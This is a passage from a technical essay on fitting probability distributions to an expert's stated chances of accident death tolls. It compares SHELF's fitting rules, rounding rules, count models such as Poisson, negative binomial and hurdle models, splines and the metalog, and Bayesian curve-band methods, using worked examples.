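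The package can also reject an expert's probabilities for a count that is often zero, because it requires at least one cumulative probability below 0.4 and at least one above 0.6. The example expert's cumulative probabilities are 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98, where 0.40 is the probability of no deaths. The test in the source file, *R/fitdist.R* (2024), requires a value strictly below 0.4, so 0.40 fails. If the expert had said 39%, the package would have fitted all the usual families.

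When the answers fail the test, the program still runs. If the user has set a lower limit, it fits an exponential distribution, which is a gamma with one parameter fixed. The one remaining parameter cannot match answers that span a factor of 1,000, and the code searches only a narrow range of values for it. For the example expert, with answers entered at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and a lower limit of zero, the fit gives a 99% chance of at least one death and a 46% chance of at least 100, compared with the expert's 60% and 10%. The output lists the gamma as the best-fitting family because no other family has an error to compare with it. A note explaining this appears in a separate part of the output.

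Setting the zeros aside does not satisfy the rule. Among years with at least one death, the same expert's cumulative probabilities are 0.50 at 10 deaths, 0.83 at 100 and 0.97 at 1,000, and the smallest is still too large. Adding a threshold at 2 or 3 deaths would probably solve the problem, as would fitting the lognormal directly with the formulas above or a spreadsheet's solver. R Observatory's *SHELF* reproduces the release notes for the April 2026 version, which list no change to this rule.

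The automatic choice of a best family can also go wrong when every answer passes the test. The second expert's cumulative probabilities are 0.30, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.98, so the package would fit all the families that suit a quantity with a lower limit. The log-Student-t has the smallest sum of squared errors, about 0.0001 against 0.0016 for the lognormal. Its degrees of freedom, which set how heavy the tails are, default to three in the package, and the fitted exceedance probabilities are then 0.699, 0.203, 0.044 and 0.014.

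But the log-Student-t has an infinite mean, whatever its parameters. The probability density of the logarithm shrinks only as a power of the logarithm, while the death toll grows exponentially with it, so each further step up the log scale adds more to the mean than the one before. The curve fitted to the second expert gives about a one-in-3,000 chance of more deaths than there are people alive. Cutting it off at 8 billion makes the mean finite but still above 400,000 deaths, a figure that nothing in the expert's four answers supports.

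The package has an option to leave the log-Student-t out of the comparison, but it is off by default. Turning it on does not help here, because the lognormal would then rank first, and the expert's answers rule out its mean of 11 deaths. The user has to notice that the log-Student-t fits the answers but has an absurd tail, and that the lognormal, the next best, does not fit. The sum of squared errors shows only the lognormal's poor fit.

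*Getting Started with SHELF*, the package's own tutorial, has a milder case. Two experts agree on the share of the vote that a candidate will win, with a median of 30% and quartiles of 25% and 40%. The log-Student-t fits best, but the program does not apply the user's upper limit of 100% to this family, so the fitted curve gives the candidate about a 1.6% chance of winning more than 100% of the vote. The tutorial suggests using the beta instead, because it stays within the limits. The beta gives a 28.3% chance of a share below 25%, where the experts said 25%, but that small error is clearly better than allowing impossible shares.

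### The generalised beta and its limits

Economists who study forecasting surveys often use the generalised beta, a beta distribution stretched to run between any two end points. Engelberg and colleagues fitted it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. It has four parameters, the end points l and r and two shape parameters a and b, and its density between the end points is

f(x) = (x − l)^(a−1) (r − x)^(b−1) / [B(a,b) (r − l)^(a+b−1)],

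where B(a,b) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. They required a and b to be greater than 1, which gives the curve a single peak somewhere between its ends.

If a forecaster put probability only in closed bins, the end points were the outer edges of those bins, and the researchers fitted only a and b, by least squares on the cumulative probabilities. If a forecaster used an open bin, they also fitted the end point on that side, within historical limits they had set.

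The method needs at least three occupied bins. Three adjacent closed bins give two cumulative probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, enough to determine two shape parameters, while two bins give only one such probability. Of the 3,173 forecasts, 2,234 had three or more occupied bins. For the other 939, Engelberg and colleagues assumed a density shaped like an isosceles triangle. Its base covered the whole bin if the forecaster used one, or all of the more probable bin and just enough of the other to match the stated probabilities if the forecaster used two. With 20% in the 2–3% bin and 80% in the 3–4% bin, for example, the base runs from about 2.54% to 4%. The triangle makes the mean, median and most likely value equal, which matters little when they all lie within a bin or two.

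This works well for inflation, because most forecasts have a central peak and a limited range. Forecasts of a death toll usually have neither. The most likely toll is often zero, which a curve that peaks above zero fits badly, and the curve needs an upper limit that the expert never gave. With a lower limit of zero and a and b above 1, even the curve that best fits the example expert's answers by squared error gives about an 85% chance of at least one death and practically no chance of 100 or more. Changing the upper limit can't fix this, because under those restrictions the curve's tail is never heavier than an exponential one.

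Some economists prefer distributions without end points, because these don't require arbitrary limits for the open bins. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, fitted two of these, the normal and the skew t, to the same survey's average answers in 142 quarters between 1981 and 2020. The skew t has four parameters and allows lopsided curves with heavy tails. It brought little gain on average, but seemed to fit better during the Great Recession, when the forecasts were more lopsided. This matters for analysts of disasters, who are interested in the unusual cases.

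Ganics and colleagues also restricted the two parameters that control the skew t's tails, so that its mean, variance and next two moments had to be finite. This avoids the infinite mean that the log-Student-t produces. For a death toll, the analyst can take the same precaution before fitting by dropping families with an infinite mean or by setting a cap on the count and justifying it.

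## Making the distribution produce whole numbers

The fitted lognormal can produce fractional values, such as 0.3 or 47.8 deaths. The analyst can either use a rule that turns each value X into a whole number N or start from a distribution that produces only whole numbers.

### Whole part or nearest integer

The last section rounded X down to its whole part, which keeps P(N≥n) equal to P(X≥n) at every whole number. The probability of a single count is then

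P(N=n) = P(X≥n) − P(X≥n+1).

Chakraborty (2015), in *Generating discrete analogues of continuous probability distributions*, surveys the ways of making a continuous distribution discrete and calls rounding X down to a whole number N possibly the easiest. The drawback is that the mean of N is lower than the mean of X, typically by about half a unit.

The other common rule is to round to the nearest integer. Values from n − ½ up to n + ½ become n, so P(N≥n) = P(X≥n−½). *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* (Maat and Bloem, 2026) applies this rule to the normal distribution. The table shows both rules applied to the lognormal that passes through the example expert's answers at 100 and 1,000 deaths (μ = 0.78, σ = 2.98).

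| | Stated by the expert | Whole part | Nearest integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(N=0) | 0.40 | 0.396 | 0.310 |
| P(N≥1) | 0.60 | 0.604 | 0.690 |
| P(N≥10) | 0.30 | 0.305 | 0.311 |
| P(N≥100) | 0.10 | 0.1000 | 0.1003 |
| P(N≥1,000) | 0.02 | 0.02000 | 0.02001 |

Half a death is a large step when the threshold is 1 and a negligible one when it is 1,000.

Either rule is acceptable, but the analyst has to use the same one for fitting and simulating. If the analyst fits this curve with the whole-part rule and then simulates with a spreadsheet's ROUND function instead of INT, deaths will occur in 69% of simulated years, rather than the 60% the expert stated.

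The nearest-integer rule places the expert's answers at 0.5, 9.5, 99.5 and 999.5. The first threshold moves a long way on the log scale and the others hardly move, so the four points no longer lie close to a straight line. The lognormal with the smallest squared error now gives exceedance probabilities of 0.606, 0.286, 0.109 and 0.030, and its mean is about 650 deaths instead of 183. Shifting the lowest threshold by half a death more than triples the mean because σ has to increase to fit the probability of zero deaths, and a larger σ also stretches the upper tail. The whole-part rule is clearly better for this expert, since it lets a two-parameter curve match all four answers. The nearest-integer rule might suit another expert's answers better.

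A third rule preserves the mean by rounding up or down at random, so that 4.3 becomes 4 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3 (Tovissodé et al., 2021, *On the Discretization of Continuous Probability Distributions Using a Probabilistic Rounding Mechanism*). This is worth doing when the mean is small. If X follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, rounding down gives a mean of 0.58 and rounding to the nearest integer gives 0.96. For the example expert's lognormal, the mean-preserving rule changes the mean by less than one death in 187 but gives a P(N=0) of 0.29.

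### Distributions defined on counts

Distributions that start from whole numbers need no rounding rule, but each one makes an assumption about how the count arises.

The **Poisson** distribution has one parameter, the mean λ:

P(N=n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

The Poisson distribution assumes that events happen independently at a fixed average rate, λ. To match the example expert's P(N=0) of 0.40, λ must be 0.916. The chance of 10 or more deaths is then about 5 in 100 million, but the expert stated 0.30. Raising λ to 30.3, the lowest mean the expert's answers allow, makes the chance of a year without deaths less than one in 10 trillion. The Poisson fails because one explosion can kill 200 people, so deaths are not independent. It might still suit the number of accidents.

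The **negative binomial** has two parameters, r and p:

P(N=n) = [Γ(n+r) / (Γ(r) n!)] pʳ (1−p)ⁿ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula describes a Poisson count whose rate follows a gamma distribution, so the rate can differ between good years and bad years. With r = 0.218 and p = 0.0149, it matches the expert's probabilities at 1 and 10 deaths, but it gives 0.028 at 100, where the expert said 0.10, and about one in 100 million at 1,000. Fitted to the expert's answers at 1 and 1,000 instead, it gives about 0.42 at 10 and 0.20 at 100, both much too high.

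The **Poisson-lognormal** gives the uncertain rate a lognormal distribution instead of a gamma:

P(N=n) = ∫ [e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!] f(λ) dλ

where f is the lognormal density. There is no simpler formula, so a computer has to do the integral. With the same μ and σ as before, it agrees with the rounded lognormal at 100 and 1,000 deaths but gives P(N=0) = 0.34. A chance element remains at low rates, because a year with an expected toll of 1 still has a 37% chance of no deaths.

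A **discretised Pareto** applies the whole-part rule to a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold:

P(N≥n) = (1 + ξn/σ)^(−1/ξ)

In this formula σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) gives an interpretation. In a geometric distribution (a negative binomial with r = 1), each unit reached leaves the same chance of at least one more. The discretised Pareto is a mixture of geometric distributions in which that chance varies from case to case. When it matches the expert's answers at 1 and 10, it gives 0.14 at 100 and 0.066 at 1,000, so its tail is too heavy. Ahmad, Gaetan and Naveau (2022), in *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data*, add flexibility at the low end. The simplest version has one extra parameter, κ:

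P(N≥n) = 1 − [1 − (1 + ξn/σ)^(−1/ξ)]^κ

This comes within 0.03 of all four answers, but its mean is infinite, because its tail exponent is below 1.

The **Zeta Tail** is a recent addition. Powers (2026), in *The Zeta Tail Distribution*, proposes it for counts of damaging events. The version that starts at zero has one parameter, a:

P(N=n) = a Σ 1/(i+a+1)^(n+2), summing over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

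Its probabilities eventually shrink by a constant factor of a + 1 at each step, as a geometric distribution's do, so its tail is not a power law despite the name. But it puts up to 65% more probability on zero than a geometric distribution with the same tail. When matched to the expert's P(N=0), it gives 0.028 at 10 deaths and practically nothing at 100.

| Distribution | P(N≥1) | P(N≥10) | P(N≥100) | P(N≥1,000) | Mean |
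|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the expert | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | at least 30 |
| Poisson, matched at 1 | 0.60 | 0.00000005 | ~0 | ~0 | 0.9 |
| Zeta Tail, matched at 1 | 0.60 | 0.028 | ~0 | ~0 | 2 |
| Negative binomial, matched at 1 and 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.00000001 | 14 |
| Discretised Pareto, matched at 1 and 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.066 | infinite |
| Extended discretised Pareto | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 | infinite |
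| Poisson-lognormal, μ and σ as above | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 187 |
| Lognormal, whole part | 0.604 | 0.305 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 187 |

The first three distributions are not long-tailed, which makes very large tolls practically impossible. *Discrete Extremes* (Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky, 2017) explains this for the Poisson and negative binomial. In a long-tailed distribution, the chance of at least one more death approaches 1 as the toll rises, so a toll that has reached 10,000 will almost surely reach 10,001. In the Poisson and negative binomial that chance settles below 1, and the Zeta Tail behaves the same way. The chance of thousands more deaths is then the product of thousands of such chances, which is close to zero.

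These distributions work well on counts that stay small. Powers fitted four of them to monthly counts of torrential rain in 12 South Korean regions over 32 years. No month had more than six events. The geometric fitted best in five regions and the Zeta Tail in four, ahead of two models with an extra parameter. This evidence is useful for modelling incidents at a single plant, but it has little bearing on a toll that may run into the thousands.

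An analyst can fit any of these distributions to answers given as bins by adding up the probabilities of the counts in each bin. *A Poisson-Multinomial Mixture Approach to Grouped and Right-Censored Counts* covers the Poisson version of this problem, for surveys with categories such as "3–4 times" and "5 or more times".

### Treating zero separately

A year may have no deaths for reasons unrelated to how deadly accidents are. Two kinds of model allow for this, and both start from an ordinary count distribution g.

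A **zero-inflated** model adds extra zeros to those that g already produces. With probability ω the count is certain to be zero, and otherwise it follows g:

P(N=0) = ω + (1−ω) g(0), and P(N=n) = (1−ω) g(n) for n ≥ 1.

A **hurdle** model replaces g's zeros altogether. It sets P(N=0) to a chosen value π and rescales the rest of g:

P(N=n) = (1−π) g(n) / (1−g(0)) for n ≥ 1.

The hurdle model can therefore have more or fewer zeros than g. It is also easier to elicit, because the expert's P(N≥1) gives π directly. ω depends on how many zeros g produces, which an expert can't be expected to know.

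To fit a hurdle model to the example expert, we set π, the probability of no deaths, to 0.40 and divide the other answers by 0.60. Among years with at least one death, the chances of reaching 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths are 0.50, 0.167 and 0.033. Counts in those years start at 1, so we draw a lognormal value Y and round it up, which makes P(N≥n) = 0.60 × P(Y>n−1). We fit Y to the chances of reaching 10 and 1,000, which correspond to Y exceeding 9 and 999. The normal scores for 0.50 and 0.033 are 0 and 1.834, and the logarithms of 9 and 999 are 2.197 and 6.907. The two-point formulas give σ = 4.710 / 1.834 ≈ 2.57 and μ ≈ 2.20.

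The hurdle model matches the expert's answers at 1, 10 and 1,000 deaths and gives 0.105 at 100, where the expert said 0.10. Its mean is about 146 deaths, compared with 187 for the plain lognormal, and its chance of 100,000 or more deaths is about one in 12,000, compared with one in 6,200. Both curves fit the answers well within rounding. The hurdle model has three parameters for four answers, so its good fit is weaker evidence in its favour.

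For this expert the zeros hardly need special treatment. The plain lognormal already gives P(N=0) = 0.396, and a zero-inflated version would need an ω of only 0.006. Ahmad and Hussain (2025), in *Flexible model for varying levels of zeros and outliers in count data*, fitted an extended discretised Pareto and a negative binomial to records of 17,577 terrorist incidents in Afghanistan, about a quarter of which killed nobody. The Pareto fitted clearly better, and adding a zero-inflation parameter did not improve either model. In their simulated data, however, zero inflation was necessary when they added 50% or 70% extra zeros.

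Modeling zero separately cannot fix a badly fitting tail. A zero-inflated Poisson with λ of about 9.7 can match the example expert at 1 and 10 deaths, but it makes 100 deaths practically impossible. The second expert from the last section gave 70%, 20%, 5% and 2%. A lognormal hurdle that matches the first three answers gives 0.7% at 1,000 deaths, which is better than the plain lognormals but only about a third of the stated 2%.

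### Spikes at other values

Zero is one case of a point mass, a probability placed on one exact value. To put probability w on a value v and spread the rest according to g, set

P(N=v) = w + (1−w) g(v), and P(N=n) = (1−w) g(n) for every other n.

*Generally–Altered, –Inflated, –Truncated and –Deflated Regression* (Yee and Ma, 2022) extends zero-inflated and hurdle models in this way to any set of values. One of its examples is the length of 4,871 hotel stays in Sardinia, which has spikes at 7 and 14 days, partly because the hotel offered discounts for whole weeks. Another is the age at which 3,263 former smokers said they had quit, which has spikes mainly at multiples of 5 and 10.

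The hotel guests really did stay for seven days, but most of the smokers' spikes probably come from people rounding an age they could not remember exactly. *Sex, lies and self-reported counts* (2014) fits a model of this kind of rounding to self-reported counts, where people report small numbers almost exactly but large ones cluster at multiples of 50.

Whether the distribution should have a spike depends on what N is. If an insurance contract pays out according to an official figure, and officials tend to publish round numbers, then N is the published figure and a spike at 100 is reasonable. If N is the true number of deaths, being round doesn't make 100 more likely than 99 or 101, and an expert who gives a round number as a best guess isn't assigning it extra probability. A spike is then reasonable only if there is a specific reason to expect an exact number, such as an accident that would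 kill everyone in a group of known size, or a reported death toll that may be exactly right, as in the war-deaths survey.

Suppose the example expert adds that 5 of the 60 percentage points for "at least one death" belong to the loss of one vessel with a crew of 40. The stated answers already include this spike at 40, so before refitting we subtract 0.05 from the answers at 1 and 10, leave those at 100 and 1,000 alone, and divide all four by 0.95. Fitting a lognormal to the adjusted answers by squared error and then adding the spike back raises the insurer's P(N≥30) from 0.19 to about 0.22. The insurer's risk now also depends heavily on whether cover starts at 40 deaths or 41, which a smooth curve would not show.

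### When a continuous fit is good enough

A quick test is to compute P(X≥n−½) and P(X≥n) at each threshold the user cares about. If the two differ by less than the expert's rounding, the choice of rule does not matter there. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation s, the difference is at most about 0.2/s, which is 0.02 if s is 10 and 0.10 if s is 2. The 0.2/s estimate doesn't work for skewed distributions. The example expert's lognormal has a very large standard deviation, yet the choice of rule changes P(N=0) by nearly nine percentage points.

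Whether to use a discrete distribution also depends on the purpose. Maat and Bloem trained neural networks to predict counts such as the number of bicycles at a rental station. For single-number predictions, ignoring the whole-number restriction usually gave smaller errors than any discrete distribution. Someone who needs the probability of each count still needs a discrete distribution.

Fitting to records of past events is riskier than fitting to an expert's probabilities. Hitz and colleagues drew 8,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution and dropped the fractional parts. They then fitted models to the roughly 700 values of 2 or more and estimated the chance of a level that is reached about once in 10,000 draws. Over 500 repetitions, the discretised Pareto gave the right answer on average, 0.10 per thousand. A continuous Pareto gave 0.04 per thousand when they shifted the data by half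 a unit, and 7.93 per thousand, about 80 times too high, when they did not.

The unshifted fit collapsed because so many of the values were tied. A continuous density can rise without limit at a repeated value, and concentrating the curve there raises its likelihood, the usual measure of fit to data. The failed curve had a higher likelihood than the shifted one. For 435 large tornado outbreaks in the United States, where the counts started at 12, the discretised Pareto and the shifted continuous Pareto were almost identical.

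Fitting at an expert's thresholds avoids this collapse because it uses only the probability of reaching each threshold, not the density at a single count. The problem returns when the analyst uses records of small accidents to check or extend the curve, so a discrete distribution is safer in that case.

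## Drawing a curve through the points without a standard distribution

The lognormal came close to all four of the example expert's answers but missed the second expert's badly, and the log-Student-t that fit the second expert's answers had an absurd tail. An analyst can instead draw a curve that passes exactly through the stated probabilities. Any such curve fits perfectly by construction, so the fit is no longer evidence for it. The analyst can then judge the curve only by how it behaves between the thresholds and above the last one, where there are no more stated probabilities to constrain it.

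The example expert gives a probability of 0.40 to no deaths, so the curve for P(N≥n) starts at 1 death, where it equals 0.60. Most of the methods below give P(N≥n) directly at every whole number, so they need no rounding rule.

### Straight lines

The simplest method gives every count within a bin the same probability. The 10–99 bin holds 90 counts, and 70 of them are 30 or more, so

P(N≥30) = 0.10 + 0.20 × 70/90 ≈ 0.26.

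Spreading the probability evenly between neighbouring points gives a straight line between them on a graph of the CDF. Economists have long treated forecasting surveys this way. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, trace the practice to a 1987 paper by Zarnowitz and Lambros.

One argument for the even spread comes from entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is under a distribution. Some statisticians, notably Jaynes, hold that an analyst should choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that match what is known. Colman (2024), in *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes*, shows that when the known facts are a few percentiles and a finite range, that distribution is exactly the even spread. If the top bin has no upper limit, no distribution has the most entropy, because the probability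 can always be spread further out. Colman also doubts that experts would accept that their stated percentiles are all they believe, especially where the density drops suddenly at the ends of the range.

For the example expert, the even spread creates sudden drops in the middle too, making 9 deaths 15 times as probable as 10, and 99 deaths 25 times as probable as 100. It also gives the highest P(N≥30) possible if larger tolls are never more likely than smaller ones. An insurer might want that number as a cautious upper limit, but it is a poor central estimate. The average probability of a single toll falls steeply from one of the expert's bins to the next, so the probability very likely falls within each bin too.

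Drawing the lines on log-log axes, with the logarithm of P(N≥n) against the logarithm of n, makes it fall. Between 10 and 100 deaths the line is

P(N≥n) = 0.30 × (n/10)^(−0.477),

where 0.477 is the base-10 logarithm of 0.30/0.10. At 30 deaths this gives 0.178. The even spread is 44% higher, although both curves pass through the same points. The difference also affects the mean. The three closed bins above zero contribute about 56 deaths under the even spread and about 30 under log-log lines, when the expert's answers allow anything from 10 to 102.

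Simulating a death toll takes one random number u between 0 and 1. If u lies between 0.10 and 0.30, the toll is 10 × (0.30/u)^(1/0.477), rounded down, so a draw of 0.20 gives 23 deaths. The segments for 1–9 and 100–999 deaths work the same way with their own slopes, and a draw above 0.60 gives no deaths.

A straight line on log-log axes is a power law, in which P(N≥n) is proportional to n^(−α). In *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024), the largest daily losses on the S&P 500 share index lie close to such a line, with α about 2.7 for the 50 largest losses and 2.9 for the 500 largest. The example expert's α rises from 0.30 between 1 and 10 deaths to 0.48 between 10 and 100 and 0.70 between 100 and 1,000, so a single power law would not describe these answers. An α below 1 causes no problem between two thresholds. But extending the last segment indefinitely would give the distribution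 an infinite mean, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains for any power law with α of 1 or less.

### Smooth curves

Straight segments have corners at the thresholds. A cubic spline avoids them by joining cubic curves smoothly, but an ordinary spline only has to pass through the points and can overshoot between them. The standard "natural" spline through the example expert's CDF, plotted against the number of deaths, reaches 1.13 at 30 deaths, which would make P(N≥30) −13%.

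A monotone cubic spline prevents this by restricting the slope at each point so that the curve never turns back. One common rule sets the slope to the harmonic mean of the slopes of the lines on either side, which stays close to the gentler of the two. On a base-10 log scale for deaths, the lines on either side of the 10-death threshold rise by 0.3 and 0.2 per factor of ten, so the slope there is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.24. At 100 deaths the slopes are 0.2 and 0.08, and the rule gives 0.114. Then, at a fraction t of the way from one threshold to the next on the log scale,

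F(t) = (2t³ − 3t² + 1)F₀ + (t³ − 2t² + t)m₀ + (3t² − 2t³)F₁ + (t³ − t²)m₁,

where F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative probabilities at the two thresholds and m₀ and m₁ are the slopes. Thirty deaths is 0.477 of the way from 10 to 100, so F = 0.811 and P(N≥30) = 0.189. The same kind of spline drawn against the number of deaths, rather than its logarithm, gives 0.209.

### The metalog

Interpolation stops at the last threshold. *The Metalog Distributions* (Keelin, 2016) presents an alternative that covers the whole range with one formula. According to the abstract, the system has unbounded, semi-bounded and bounded versions and nearly unlimited flexibility of shape.

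Most distributions start from a formula for the probability of a value. The metalog starts from the value at a given cumulative probability y. Khokhlov (2021), in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*, sets the formula out term by term. With four terms it is

M(y) = a₁ + a₂ ln(y/(1−y)) + a₃ (y−0.5) ln(y/(1−y)) + a₄ (y−0.5).

The first two terms alone give the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. The third term mainly makes it lopsided, and the fourth mainly changes its peakedness. Later terms use higher powers of (y−0.5), alternately with and without the logarithm.

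Each coefficient only multiplies a term, so fitting the curve means solving linear equations. Four points and four terms give an exact fit. With more points than terms, ordinary linear regression finds the coefficients.

A death toll cannot be negative, so the suitable version sets ln X = M(y) and rounds X down to get N. The example expert's thresholds of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths lie at cumulative probabilities of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98, which gives

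- 0 = a₁ − 0.405a₂ + 0.041a₃ − 0.10a₄
- 2.303 = a₁ + 0.847a₂ + 0.169a₃ + 0.20a₄
- 4.605 = a₁ + 2.197a₂ + 0.879a₃ + 0.40a₄
- 6.908 = a₁ + 3.892a₂ + 1.868a₃ + 0.48a₄

The solution is a₁ = 0.716, a₂ = 0.897, a₃ = 0.491 and a₄ = 3.720. At y = 0.5 every term but the first is zero, so the median is exp(0.716), or about 2 deaths. Each simulated value comes from a random draw of y. For example, y = 0.75 gives X = 15.9, so N is 15.

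| Curve through the example expert's answers | P(N≥30) | P(N≥300) |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread within bins | 0.256 | 0.082 |
| Monotone cubic, against deaths | 0.209 | 0.062 |
| Lines on log-log axes | 0.178 | 0.046 |
| Monotone cubic, against log deaths | 0.189 | 0.050 |
| Four-term metalog for log deaths | 0.189 | 0.049 |
| Lognormal through 100 and 1,000 | 0.190 | 0.049 |

The last four rows are nearly the same, and the choice among them matters less than the expert's rounding. The important choice is whether to work with deaths or their logarithm. When thresholds rise by factors of ten, I expect almost any sensible curve on the log scale to be good enough.

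### Why the metalog needs checking

A metalog can fit every point and still not be a distribution, because the linear equations don't force M(y) to rise with y. If we fit the four-term formula to the example expert's tolls instead of their logarithms, the 70th percentile is 10 deaths, below the median of 69. The analyst has to check that M(y) keeps rising as y goes from 0 to 1, for instance by computing it at a thousand values of y.

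The tail of the log version needs as much care. As y approaches 1, (y−0.5) approaches 0.5, and the formula becomes approximately

ln X ≈ a₁ + a₄/2 + (a₂ + a₃/2) ln(1/(1−y)).

Since 1−y is the probability of exceeding X, this is a power law with exponent 1/(a₂ + a₃/2). Using more terms lengthens the sum in the denominator, but the tail remains a power law unless that sum is exactly zero, in which case the distribution has an upper limit.

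For the example expert, the sum is 0.897 + 0.245 = 1.142, so the exponent is about 0.88 and the mean is infinite. Capping the toll at a million deaths gives a mean of about 300, and capping it at 8 billion gives about 1,200. The lognormal, which is nearly identical below 1,000 deaths, has a mean of 187.

The 0.88 follows from four answers about thresholds of 1,000 deaths or fewer. No one chose it directly, and it is very sensitive to those answers. The table shows what happens if the expert's 2% for 1,000 or more deaths is really 1% or 3%, with the other answers unchanged.

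| Stated P(N≥1,000) | P(N≥30) | Tail exponent | P(N≥100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.193 | 1.68 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.189 | 0.88 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.03 | 0.183 | 0.52 | 1 in 370 |

Across the range of plausible rounding in the expert's answers, the chance of 100,000 or more deaths varies by a factor of nearly 500, while P(N≥30) varies by one percentage point. Even the answer about whether anyone dies affects the tail. The exponent falls to 0.79 if P(N≥1) is 0.55 instead of 0.60, and rises to 0.93 if it is 0.65. It is hard to see why a belief about accident-free years should affect the estimated chance of 100,000 or more deaths.

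The 1% row also fails the validity check, because M(y) falls as y rises from 0 to about 0.12. This does no harm here because those values of y lie inside the 40% probability that the expert gave to no deaths. The analyst can set N to zero whenever y is below 0.40 and use the curve above that.

The second expert's probabilities, 2% for 1,000 or more deaths but only 5% for 100 or more, produce a valid four-term metalog with an exponent of 0.32. This distribution gives about a one-in-10,000 chance of more deaths than there are people alive. The metalog interpolates well between thresholds but is a poor guide beyond them, so above 1,000 deaths it would be better to replace it with a tail chosen for a stated reason.

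Khokhlov derives exact formulas for a metalog's average beyond any percentile, which is useful to an insurer. The formulas apply to the version without logarithms, so they don't help with a death toll.

### Keeping many curves instead of one

All the methods so far produce one curve, which doesn't show how different another reasonable curve would have been. Colman argues that picking a single distribution from the countless ones that match an expert's percentiles biases the final uncertainty by an unknown amount in an unknown direction. It is more careful to keep a range of curves and report how much the answer varies across them.

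Oakley and O'Hagan's 2007 method draws the curve with a Gaussian process. The analyst starts with a normal curve as a guess at the expert's density and states how far the real density might stray from it. The Gaussian process treats the heights of the density at any set of points as jointly normal, with neighbouring heights strongly correlated so that the curve is smooth. The probability of a bin is the area under the density across that bin, which is in effect a sum of heights, so it is normal too. Once the expert gives the bin's probability, standard formulas update the whole curve. The result is a best estimate of the density with an uncertainty band that is narrow where the expert's answers constrain the curve and wide elsewhere.

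Beyond the last threshold, the expert's probabilities do little to update the starting guess, so that guess largely determines the tail. For this reason, Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley (2007), in *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, start from a t distribution instead of a normal one. Their method also accepts other judgements, such as the most likely value or whether the density is rising or falling at a given point. Asking whether the density is rising or falling saves substantial computing time. Heavier tails are a sensible default for rare disasters, but they are the analyst's assumption, not something the expert said.

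Colman points out that some of the curves the Gaussian process generates are not valid densities because they give negative probabilities, and that discarding them can make the method very slow. In his thesis, Colman instead builds the curves from a limited set of points, imposing the constraints from the start, and tries the method on wave heights in an elicitation with a hydrodynamicist. The expert's judgements included a range of 13 to 19 metres for the wave height reached once in ten years. Few experts on accident deaths could give an upper limit with that much confidence.

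Wadsworth and Niemi (2025) object in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* that splines, metalogs and least-squares fits all ignore the error in the percentiles themselves. Their model treats the percentiles as if someone had estimated them from a sample of n observations, so the error in a cumulative probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), and errors at neighbouring thresholds are correlated. They tested the model on forecasts from the 2023–24 US flu forecasting competition, where the percentiles come from computer models.

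An expert has no sample, so n becomes a judgement about how precise the person's stated probabilities are. With n = 100, the example expert's 60% has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, and the 30%, 10% and 2% have errors of about 4.6, 3.0 and 1.4. These are close to the working ranges suggested earlier for rounded answers, though somewhat wider for the two smallest probabilities. This makes the method attractive, but Wadsworth and Niemi state that percentiles give no information about values above the highest one.

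### Borrowing from the other experts

The model of Bassetti and colleagues uses the rest of the panel to learn about each member. It has three layers:

- Each forecaster has a private distribution, which is a mixture of two normal curves. One can be wide and the other narrow, or they can have separate peaks.
- The probabilities that the forecaster reports are a noisy version of the private ones. The noise allows for small errors and for rounding down to zero. Before seeing the data, the model expects a forecaster whose real probability for a bin is 2.5% to report zero about 5% of the time.
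- Forecasters belong to types, such as "low average, high uncertainty". The model does not fix the number of types in advance, and for 30 forecasters it expects about four.

The method produces a large set of possible curves for each person, so it can handle answers that standard fits cannot use. One forecaster in the US survey gave some probability to output growth of −2% to −1% and of 1% to 3%, but none to anything in between. Taken literally, this answer means the forecaster expected either a recession or an expansion and ruled out stagnation. The reporting layer also allows for the simpler explanation that the forecaster reported a small probability as zero.

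In three of the four cases that Bassetti and colleagues show, generalised beta and normal curves fit the stated probabilities poorly and lie outside the likely range under their own model. In one case, a forecaster in late 2008 put 80% on falling prices, a bin with no lower limit, and the model's curves spread out widely there. This wide spread is appropriate because the survey gave very little information about how far that person thought prices might fall.

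Bassetti and colleagues prove that as the panel grows, the model recovers the true pattern of answers, but it recovers the underlying curves only at the edges of the bins. Between the edges and beyond the last one, the curves still depend on the mixture of normals and the starting assumptions. They recommend repeating the analysis with different choices, and report that using three normals instead of two made no meaningful difference in their own analysis. Adding a third component is a weaker check for a death toll, because three lognormals have much the same kind of tail as two.

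Borrowing also has a drawback on a small panel. If nine experts think large accidents are very unlikely and one has a good reason to disagree, a model that groups people into types may treat some of the disagreement as noise. I'd use this approach for a panel of 30 or more, but not for a panel of ten.

### Bounds from a limit on roughness

Bayesian methods produce a band of curves, but its width depends on the starting assumptions, which can be hard to explain to a client. Almuzara and colleagues use a more transparent method. They find the lowest and highest values that a quantity can take among all reasonably smooth densities that match the respondent's probabilities exactly.

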